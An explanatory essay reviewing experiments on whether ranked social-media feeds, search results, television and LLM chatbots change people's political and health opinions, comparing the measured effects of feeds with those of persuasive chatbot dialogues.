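# Ranking Existing Content versus Generating Tailored Persuasive Dialogue

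## What is the difference between ranking content and composing an argument?

A recommender selects and orders existing items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Facebook's Feed and the For You page on X are recommenders. A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time. Most people use one as a chatbot, which composes a reply to what they type. Researchers have run experiments on whether either kind of system changes what people think. Most experiments that alter the order of a feed shift political views little. Chatbots instructed to persuade have shifted views more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured shifts of around ten points on a 100-point scale after conversations averaging nine minutes.

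One possible explanation for the gap is that a recommender can only choose among items that already exist. If nobody has written the argument that would change a particular person's mind, a recommender can't supply it by reordering those items, whereas a language model can write it on the spot. This explanation is appealing, but feeds and chatbots differ in several other ways that could also explain the gap.

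### One worry in two systems

Suppose a mother's twelve-year-old has not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and throat cancers. The mother has nothing against vaccines in general, but she worries that this one is too new for anyone to know its lifetime effects.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, divides the ranking of a user's feed into four steps. The system first gathers everything that her friends, her groups and the Pages she follows have shared, except posts that moderators or software have flagged. In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) put the number of available posts at more than 1,000 per user per day on average. The system then considers signals about each post, such as who wrote it, how she has dealt with that person before, whether it is a photo or a link, and how many friends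 liked it. A lightweight model uses these signals to cut the posts to about 500. Further models then predict what she will do with each remaining post, for instance whether she will scroll past it, or click through to an outside website and how long she will stay there. Finally, the system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it. A parallel system, which Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes, does much the same with public content from accounts she does not follow.

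The published description of the For You feed on X makes the arithmetic plainer. A model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. For user *i* and post *j*,

$$S_{ij} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{user } i \text{ takes action } k \text{ on post } j)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of action *k*. With invented numbers, let a like count 1 and a reply count 10. A neighbour's anxious post about the vaccine has a 6% chance of a like from this mother and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. A health agency's chart of long-term safety data has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and scores 0.05. The neighbour's post goes near the top. Nothing in the sum stands for her worry, or for what she will believe after reading. The chart might be exactly what would settle her mind, and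 it might sit at position 300.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of a chatbot with parents in almost her situation. They recruited parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine, or who were unsure, and asked them to rate a list of reasons for not vaccinating, which included the vaccine's newness. About a week later, they gave each parent's top-rated reason to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and instructed it to encourage vaccination.

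A model in that position takes the instruction and the worry as input and generates a message, perhaps about how many years doctors have followed vaccinated children. When the mother answers, her reply is added to the end of the text, and the model generates its next message from all of it. If her reply shows that she is mainly worried about her daughter's fertility, the next message can address that. Parents in the trial typed an average of about 63 words each, while the chatbot in its default style produced about 820.

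A system can also both write and rank. In one version of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a chatbot draft at least twelve possible replies at every turn, then used a reward model (here, one trained to predict which reply would change the person's opinion most) to pick the one to send. This is a small recommender, but it differs from a feed in two ways: the candidates are written after the person has spoken, and they are ranked by predicted change in opinion rather than by clicks and replies. Comparing it with a feed therefore could not show which difference mattered.

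### What "tailored dialogue" bundles together

The chatbot in the vaccine trial supplied new text, fitted it to the person, and reacted to her replies. These features usually occur together, so the effect of one can easily be credited to another, but they can also occur separately. A 200-word message that GPT-4o writes once for everybody to read is new text, but it is neither tailored to the reader nor responsive to replies. A clinic that keeps ten leaflets, one for each common worry, and gives a mother the one on long-term safety has fitted its message to her without writing new text. Older rule-based health chatbots can react to what a user enters by sending prewritten lines.

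A static message is a finished text that a person reads but cannot reply to, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The clinic's leaflet and GPT-4o's 200-word message are both static. In a live dialogue, an AI writes each reply after reading what the person has said. When a live dialogue persuades people more than a static message does, the result alone does not show which feature of the dialogue was responsible.

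A message can fit a person's traits or their beliefs. Trait tailoring fits it to demographics, personality or party. A campaign that knows the mother is 43, religious and conservative might send her a video of a conservative doctor who goes to church. Belief tailoring fits the message to the reasons and objections she has stated, so the campaign would send her something about long-term follow-up, whoever presents it. Two women with identical traits can have quite different worries, so a video chosen for their traits may not address either woman's worries.

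Researchers often use "personalization" to cover tailoring to both a person's beliefs and their traits. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, gave some models a participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it, which is belief tailoring. They gave other models the same information plus nine demographic and political details, which adds trait tailoring. Their overall figure for the effect of personalization averages across these methods.

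A recommender has plenty of data for trait tailoring, since years of clicks are good evidence of what a person is like. It has much less for belief tailoring, because a click on an article about vaccines does not reveal what the reader doubts. The limit is in the system's information about the reader rather than in the posts it can rank. Somebody could ask the mother for her reason and then search the existing posts for the best answer to it.

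### An early version of the argument

The contrast between thin mass media and rich personal conversation predates today's chatbots. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, when GPT-3 was the model to experiment with. She argued that people had probably overestimated the impact of social-media persuasion, citing the small measured effects of canvassing and media exposure. She also noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

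She thought that "existing persuasion is very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than media do, and AI systems could supply that kind of contact to many people at once. She also expected that knowing the causal structure of someone's beliefs would allow more targeted persuasion, which is close to what belief tailoring means here.

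This is related to the fixed-stock claim but not quite the same. Barnes thought time with somebody who responds was scarce, and a library of every possible argument would not make it less so. She was tentative, giving a 30% chance that persuasive companion bots would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range planning, and she called her probabilities "very made-up numbers". One commenter on the post disagreed, saying tools that feed people selected content already existed and were already having big effects.

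### How experiments measure a change of mind

To find out who is right, researchers need to know what people would have thought without the message. Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 parents to four groups. A control group of 324 received no message, 325 parents read an official leaflet from their own country's health authorities, and two groups of 324 each talked with a version of the chatbot. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the treatment caused it.

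The parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate within a year. Ratings rose by an average of 9.2 points across all four groups, but that rise alone doesn't show a persuasive effect, since people may answer differently the second time for other reasons. The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between those who received a treatment and the control group. If the treated parents end at 40 and the control group at 30, the effect is 10 points, regardless of where either group started.

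Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely values are spread. Before the trial, the parents' average rating was 27.4 with an SD of about 34, a very wide spread for a 100-point scale. The default chatbot's effect was 0.48 SD and the leaflet's was 0.53. Sehgal and colleagues divided by the narrower spread that remained after allowing for each parent's starting rating. The SD of the parents' changes, 25 points, suggests that the chatbot's gain was no more than about 12 points. Multiplying 0.48 by the starting SD of 34 would overstate it as 16.

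These numbers measure opinion at one moment. Forty-five days later, none of the groups reported more vaccinations than the control group. The numbers also count honest persuasion and trickery together. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for deceiving them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that there may be no clear line between the two in practice, for example when someone uses facts selectively.

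### Four explanations for weak feeds

If recommenders are limited by having to choose from existing content, a system that can write its own should persuade better, even when both have the same goal, are measured against the same comparison and get the same attention. Few experiments keep all three conditions equal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) approached the question from the opposite direction by keeping a catalogue of e-books fixed and letting a chatbot talk about them.

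A rival explanation is the goal of the ranking. Feeds rank mostly for engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent, rather than for changing minds, so they are weak evidence of how well a system could persuade by selecting existing content. Meta publishes a long list of the predictions behind its Feed, and none of the significant ones it describes is about a change of opinion. If this explanation is right, ranking the same content by predicted persuasive effect would make it a good deal more persuasive, and the mother's safety chart would move up from position 300.

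Another possibility is that feeds do influence people but the usual experiments cannot detect it, because they compare one feed with another. Facebook users can switch to a feed in reverse chronological order, and an experiment that assigns some of them to it measures the effect of the ordering. Both groups still read existing posts, many of them from the same friends, so the comparison cannot measure the influence of anything the two feeds have in common.

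The vaccine trials show how much a chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. GPT-4o had a clear effect compared with no message but no advantage over the leaflet, and a researcher who had run only the second comparison might have concluded that chatbots do not persuade. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a trial that recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025, had the same structure. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, a dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and an official brochure raised them by 8.0, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025), a trial in China, compared two weeks' access to a chatbot with usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their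 daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% in the usual-care group. These results cannot be used to rank the three chatbots because the trials did not all compare them with the same alternatives.

Attention is the remaining candidate. People can scroll past posts in a feed, and Meta's models even predict which ones a user will skip, whereas a person in a dialogue has to read and answer. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part. If he is right, a good existing text should do well once people read it, and the trial by Sehgal and colleagues comes close to testing this. Every parent in the leaflet group had to keep the text on screen for at least three minutes, and 98% of those who responded said they had read it carefully. The leaflet matched the chatbot, even though it was several hundred words of stock text that wasn't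 tailored to any parent's particular worry.

That result fits poorly with the fixed-stock claim, but it comes from short conversations with a model that is now old, on a single subject where health agencies have had years to work out what parents ask. Among parents who opened the survey, 39 and 33 in the two chatbot groups also left before giving a final rating, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. The American trial offers some support for the claim, because its dialogue was more likely than the brochure to produce jumps of more than 30 points, as one might expect if some parents had a worry that the brochure did not address. But the researchers made that comparison post hoc, and nobody yet knows whether the parents whose ratings jumped were the ones with unusual worries.

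## How much have ranked feeds changed people's views?

Some of the largest experiments on feeds ran on Facebook and Instagram around the American presidential election of November 2020. University researchers designed them with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms and could alter the feeds of users who agreed to take part. Meta could not block the results, and the university researchers took no money from the company. Each experiment changed one feature of the feed for about three months and compared those users with a control group.

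Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the simplest change, switching the ranking off. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The new feed did not significantly change how polarized they were on the issues, how much they knew about politics, or their affective polarization. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

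A second team removed reshares, the posts that users pass on from somebody else. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), people without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events, although the researchers were unsure whether that would hold for Facebook users in general. The researchers detected no change in people's beliefs or opinions.

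### Fewer posts from one's own side

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that social media traps people in echo chambers. Facebook software estimates whether a user leans left or right, and the team scored Pages and groups by their audiences' leanings. For half of the participants, the team then moved all posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups down the feed, including non-political posts. The analysis covered 23,377 people.

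The treatment substantially reduced exposure to like-minded sources, which supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and the share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Treated users also became more likely to click, like or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

After the election, while the altered feeds were still running, the researchers measured eight political outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on every outcome.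 On a 100-point scale where answers have an SD of 30, 0.03 SD is about one point and 0.12 SD is less than four. They also tested whether some groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, reacted more strongly, but none of the 272 estimates was significant.

These results are precise, but the treatment removed a fairly small amount of political content. The average person in the control group viewed 267 items a day, including 143 from like-minded sources. In the treated group, the average person viewed 92 items from like-minded sources. Political content made up about 7% of what the median American user saw, so if the same share applies to the 51 missing items, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. People also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites, which the treatment did not change.

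Nyhan and colleagues also reduced like-minded content rather than adding more, because they thought it would be unethical to risk polarizing people. They acknowledge that the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects, so adding such content could increase polarization more than reducing it lowers polarization.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did add slant to the recommendations. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and took the links between videos from YouTube's own recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage.

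In the first three experiments, each participant started with a "seed" video that argued for one side. The site then offered four videos to watch next, up to four times. Some people got balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted ones, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the opposite side. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

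Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and conservatives with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so much of this reflects which videos were recommended.

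Opinions mostly did not change. In each of the three experiments, the researchers compared slanted with balanced recommendations for four groups: liberals, conservatives, moderates who had started with a liberal video, and moderates who had started with a conservative one. Two of the twelve comparisons were significant. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, conservatives moved 3 points to the right on a 100-point scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 5 points. Five points may not be trivial compared with the roughly ten that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after conversations with chatbots. But neither effect appeared in the other minimum-wage experiment, which had the same design but drew participants from a different source. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of about 2 to 4 points, so smaller ones might have gone undetected.

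One other comparison did produce a shift. The researchers randomly assigned moderates to a liberal or a conservative seed video. Among those who then got slanted recommendations, people who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than people who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the difference was not detectable. Liu and colleagues attribute this shift to the first video and take it as a sign that their method could have detected an effect of the algorithm. The comparison is also between a run of videos that leans right and one that leans left, a stronger contrast than three videos out of four against two out of four. Existing videos could apparently move moderates a little when the difference in what they saw was large enough.

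The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations draw people towards ever more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed level, although moderates again differed according to which side they had watched. The real recommendations the team collected from YouTube did not grow more extreme. If anything, extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly milder ones.

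Liu and colleagues point out that their design kept the supply of videos largely fixed. The recommendations also were not personalized to anyone's viewing history. The study measured opinions straight after a single session, so it did not measure the effect of watching such videos every evening for a year.

### Switching X's algorithm on, and switching it off

All the Meta experiments altered ranked feeds that people were already using. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving a ranked feed to people who weren't using one. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a "Following" tab, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and a "For you" tab, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. Since anyone could change the setting, the researchers did not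 need X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the tabs, and paid them to stay there. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Some of the 1,206 chronological-feed users were randomly assigned to turn the algorithm on, and some of the 3,759 algorithmic-feed users were assigned to turn it off. The effects in the table come from comparing people who changed feeds with similar people who did not, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

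| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 percentage points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 percentage points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 SD |
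| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD | +0.002 SD |

Having Republican priorities here means treating issues such as inflation, immigration and crime as important. Each person's score ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of a third. The average was 0.425 among those who switched the algorithm on and 0.378 among those who stayed with the chronological feed.

The confidence intervals are wide because only a quarter of the sample could switch the algorithm on, and several come close to zero. The combined index offers the best protection against a chance finding because it replaces several separate tests with one. Its result would be unlikely if there were no effect (P = 0.004), but the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

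None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. If leaving the algorithm reversed the effect of joining it, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It barely changed, even though the group was three times as large, which would have made a fall of that size easier to detect.

### Why leaving the algorithm might not undo its effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, but the share of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. It also gave political activists a larger share of posts and cut the share from news organizations from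 26.7% to 11.3%.

People who saw these posts began to follow some of the accounts that posted them. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also followed more activist accounts, and the increase was entirely in conservative ones. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same mix of accounts.

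Suppose a man switches from the chronological feed to "For you", and the algorithm shows him a conservative commentator he has never heard of. He likes her posts and follows her, so they will still appear if he later returns to the chronological feed. An experiment that begins when he returns would find little change in what he reads or thinks, even though the algorithm introduced him to her. The researchers checked for this by examining people's chronological feeds after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout.

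This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where users had spent years with the algorithm before Guess and colleagues took it away. But the evidence is stronger for some links than for others. The experiment shows that switching the algorithm on changed both people's opinions and the accounts they followed, but not that the new accounts caused the change in opinions, because nobody assigned people to follow them. The data on accounts and feeds also come from smaller groups, such as the 599 people who ran the browser extension at the end.

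Another possible explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Users had to opt in to the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers say that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, might contribute.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond X in 2023. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly reacted, but the sample was too small to confirm this. X was unusually political, and Gauthier and colleagues note that results like theirs depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. A feed that favoured both sides equally might push different users in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

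### What a comparison between two feeds can measure

All these experiments replace one selection of posts or videos with another. Let $Y_A$ be a person's opinion after some weeks with an algorithmic feed, $Y_C$ the same person's opinion after those weeks with a chronological feed, and $Y_0$ their opinion after the same weeks with no feed at all. The experiment estimates the average of

$$Y_A - Y_C = (Y_A - Y_0) - (Y_C - Y_0)$$

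The first bracket is the influence of the algorithmic feed and the second is the influence of the chronological one. If each feed moves people eight points towards some opinion, the measured effect will be zero. The effects of anything the two feeds have in common, including the habit of checking them, cancel out. $Y_A - Y_C$ is therefore the right quantity for judging whether Facebook should change its ranking, but it could be far too small as an estimate of how much Facebook influences people.

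The chatbot trials usually estimate something closer to $Y_A - Y_0$, because their control group gets no persuasive message. Comparing a null result from a feed experiment with a ten-point result from a chatbot trial therefore exaggerates the difference between the two technologies' effects.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether come closer to measuring a feed's full influence. Gauthier and colleagues cite two. In the first, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In the second, from the 2020 election, leaving Facebook lowered Trump's net vote, as participants reported it, but not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Part of the 2018 result comes from a question about how often people had seen news that explained each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would change people's answers to that question even if their feelings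 about the parties stayed the same.

Another limitation, which Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their design cannot capture what Facebook had already done to its users or what builds up over years. A hypothetical effect of 0.015 SD, for example, would have been too small for them to detect reliably. If it recurred every three months for ten years and never faded, it would add up to 0.6 SD, more than the leaflet's effect in the vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues. That is not a realistic forecast, since the effects of political messages often fade. There is also some evidence against a large build-up. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between long-standing users and people who had joined Facebook more recently, and affective polarization in the United States was rising well before social media existed.

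These experiments also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. When researchers alter a user's feed, the user's friends keep theirs and go on posting and talking to the user as before. People who write posts have no reason to change what they write, because the experiment affects only a tiny part of their audience. If a platform-wide change kept angry posts from reaching people, some writers would presumably write fewer of them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the experiment by Guess and colleagues.

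The objection also matters for the idea that recommenders are weak because they can only choose from existing content. That content is fixed when the system ranks it, but over months the ranking helps determine what people make. A recommender cannot write an argument for a particular reader, but it can reward thousands of authors for writing the kind of argument that gets clicks.

### Where "limited influence" is a fair description

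The finding of little effect holds best for partisanship and affective polarization, and only for changes in ranking that last for weeks. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X all found effects close to zero, and the YouTube experiments found almost nothing. These attitudes may be slow to change, but moving hostile partisan posts up or down within X's feed did alter affective polarization. Feelings may also change briefly. The study of engagement and divisive content asked Twitter users how they felt after each tweet. Tweets picked for engagement left them feeling worse about the other political side than tweets from the chronological feed did, though it is not known for how long.

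Ranked feeds have had much clearer effects on behaviour and knowledge than on views. Changing a feed altered how long people spent on the platform, what they watched and whom they followed, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about the news.

Opinions on policies and current events fall in between. The Meta experiments found no significant change in them, and the YouTube experiments found small changes in a minority of tests. On X, switching the algorithm on moved them by about 0.12 SD. The vaccine leaflet had an effect more than four times as large (0.53 SD), but parents had to spend time on the leaflet and gave their ratings straight afterwards. If X's published formula describes the 2023 feed reasonably well, the shift in opinions on X was a by-product of ranking for engagement.

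## How persuasive is existing material when it is chosen in order to persuade?

If feeds change few opinions because they rank for engagement, existing material should have more influence when somebody selects it for its effect on people. Researchers have tried this with posts on X, search results, television news and campaign advertisements. In some experiments, people scrolled much as they usually do. In others, researchers paid them to watch something or showed it to them in the middle of a survey. These are less comparable to feeds, because a ranking system can put an item at the top of the screen but can't make anyone read it.

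### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) re-ranked X's feed without the company's help. In the summer before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited American Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order. A large language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.

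The study lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. They then ran two experiments in parallel, which 1,256 people completed. In one, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, so that these users saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they inserted an average of about 11 hostile posts a day that agreed with the user's politics. These posts came from other participants' feeds and raised exposure by 23%.

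The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the researchers registered both experiments in advance, the effects went in opposite directions as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, 3.2 degrees warmer and 2.6 degrees colder. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the final survey found no lasting difference in emotions.

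Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth with about three years of the long-term growth in affective polarization in the United States. The comparison reflects how slowly the national average moves as much as how strongly a feed affects warmth.

Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment found no effect on affective polarization but this one did, probably in part because it targeted more relevant posts. Most of the posts that Nyhan's team moved had nothing to do with politics, whereas Piccardi's team picked out the roughly one post in ten that seemed likely to make people dislike their political opponents. Piccardi's team also excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of those they screened. The two results may also be closer than they look. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 degrees, this experiment's change of 2.1 degrees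 is 0.08 SD, and Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more.

Participants in this experiment paid close to normal attention to their feeds. They received $20 for finishing, and the researchers asked them to use X every day in a web browser and sent reminders. But nobody had to read the inserted posts, and the median participant spent 19 minutes a day on the feed. About three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The comparison with an ordinary feed is therefore fair, at least for politically interested people during an election campaign.

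The new ranking did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted content, although the study might have missed small changes. X could probably have pursued this goal without losing much engagement. A more exact goal might also have produced a larger effect, because the researchers chose posts using a theory of what polarizes people, without measuring how much each post did so.

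### Changing the order of search results

Search engines offer a cleaner test because researchers can give everyone the same pages and change only the order. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the first experiments of this kind in 2015 and named the result the "search engine manipulation effect". *The Multiple Platforms Effect* describes that study as five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India.

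Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the method to subjects other than elections. In their first experiment, 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence read a short paragraph for it and another against it, and stated which view they favoured. They then had up to 15 minutes to learn more on an imitation of Google, which offered 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group got the pages most favourable to AI first, a second group got the most critical pages first, and the control group got the two kinds alternating. Participants then answered the same questions again.

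Before the search, 124 of the 246 people in the two groups shown slanted results favoured the side their results would promote. Afterwards, 155 did. Epstein and Li report this as a "manipulation power" of 25%, because 155 is 25% more than 124. Support in those groups rose by about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. Manipulation power was 30.9% in an experiment on fracking and 17.8% in one on whether people are born gay or choose to be.

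The distinction matters for the much larger figures from the election studies. Epstein and Robertson's 2016 conference paper, *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, described shifts in undecided voters' preferences of 20% or more, and of up to 80% in some demographic groups. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes this as shifting the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. But if half of a group favours a candidate at the start, a 20% increase in that candidate's supporters means that one voter in ten has changed sides, not one in five.

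Even after this correction, the effects are large. Participants in the AI experiment also marked their view on an 11-point scale, and on average they moved almost one step towards the promoted side, which is close to 10 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.3 SD. In the fracking experiment, the average shift was about 12 points. Because one group was pushed towards each side, any general drift of opinion during the search should largely cancel out. These shifts are similar in size to those Hackenburg and colleagues measured after conversations with chatbots, although every group in the search experiments had the same pages.

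The order of the results has so much influence because people read only a few of the pages. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes a later election experiment in which 208 people saw ordinary search results slanted towards one candidate. They clicked on about four pages and spent just over four minutes searching. The number favouring the promoted candidate rose by 44%. Their impression of that candidate barely changed, but their rating of the opponent fell from 7.1 to 4.4. Apparently, putting existing criticism of the opponent where people would find it was enough to shift their preferences.

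The result is weaker evidence about feeds than it first appears, for several reasons. The AI and fracking experiments included only people without strong views, whereas most of the feed experiments included committed partisans. The slant was also extreme. Anyone who never left the first screen saw results from only one side, while the slanted recommendations in the YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues still included one video in four from the other side. In the AI experiment, 38% of those shown slanted results noticed the bias, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected of them.

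Most replications of the finding come from one circle of researchers. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reproduced the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries while testing designs that might reduce it. Epstein also co-wrote the work with Li. Replications by teams with no connection to him would be stronger evidence.

The researchers let participants choose which pages to read, but paid them to research a subject that most had never cared about. Otherwise, somebody without a view on fracking may never search for it. People who do search want an answer, so they read the results with a kind of attention they rarely give a feed. The experiments are therefore better evidence about search engines than about Facebook.

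### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Partisan television has been used to test persuasion on people who already have strong views. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used viewing data to find registered voters who regularly watched Fox News, a conservative channel, and almost never watched its more liberal rival CNN. These people reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% identified as Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned 304 of the 763 participants to watch CNN during September 2020 and left the rest to their usual habits.

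The researchers paid participants $15 an hour to watch CNN and quizzed them regularly on what it had shown. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. That is about 25 hours a month, for which a typical participant would have earned around $370. Before the experiment, participants had watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, so the payments increased their viewing at least fifty-fold.

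*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) reports that Fox viewers who watched CNN learned about the subjects it covered and became more moderate in their attitudes on those subjects. The Yale Alumni Magazine reports shifts of 6 to 7 points. Participants did not change their party, and many of the effects later faded. The figures may understate the effect of switching channels completely, because the researchers did not tell participants to stop watching Fox, according to the fact-checking website Truth or Fiction.

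Broockman and Kalla attribute the change partly to facts. Partisan channels on opposite sides often report different things, so a month of CNN gave Fox viewers information they had not come across before. This bears on the fixed-stock claim because the material that influenced these viewers already existed. Most of them could presumably have watched it at any time but had not.

The experiment is less informative about content ranked in order to persuade. CNN's journalists were not trying to win over Fox viewers in particular, and the researchers chose a whole channel rather than its most persuasive reports. A recommender that put the same reports at the top of Fox viewers' feeds would not pay them $15 an hour to watch, and many would scroll past.

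### Picking the best advertisement

Political campaigns often test several advertisements before deciding which to broadcast. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such tests from the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Campaigns supporting Democratic candidates had paid the company Swayable to run them. The tests covered 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Each person watched either one of the advertisements or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers received every test that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold those with poor results.

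The average advertisement had a small effect. The table gives the results on a 100-point scale. The last column shows the SD of the true effects, which the researchers estimated by removing the differences between advertisements that chance alone would produce.

| Elections | Average effect of one advertisement | SD of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
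| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

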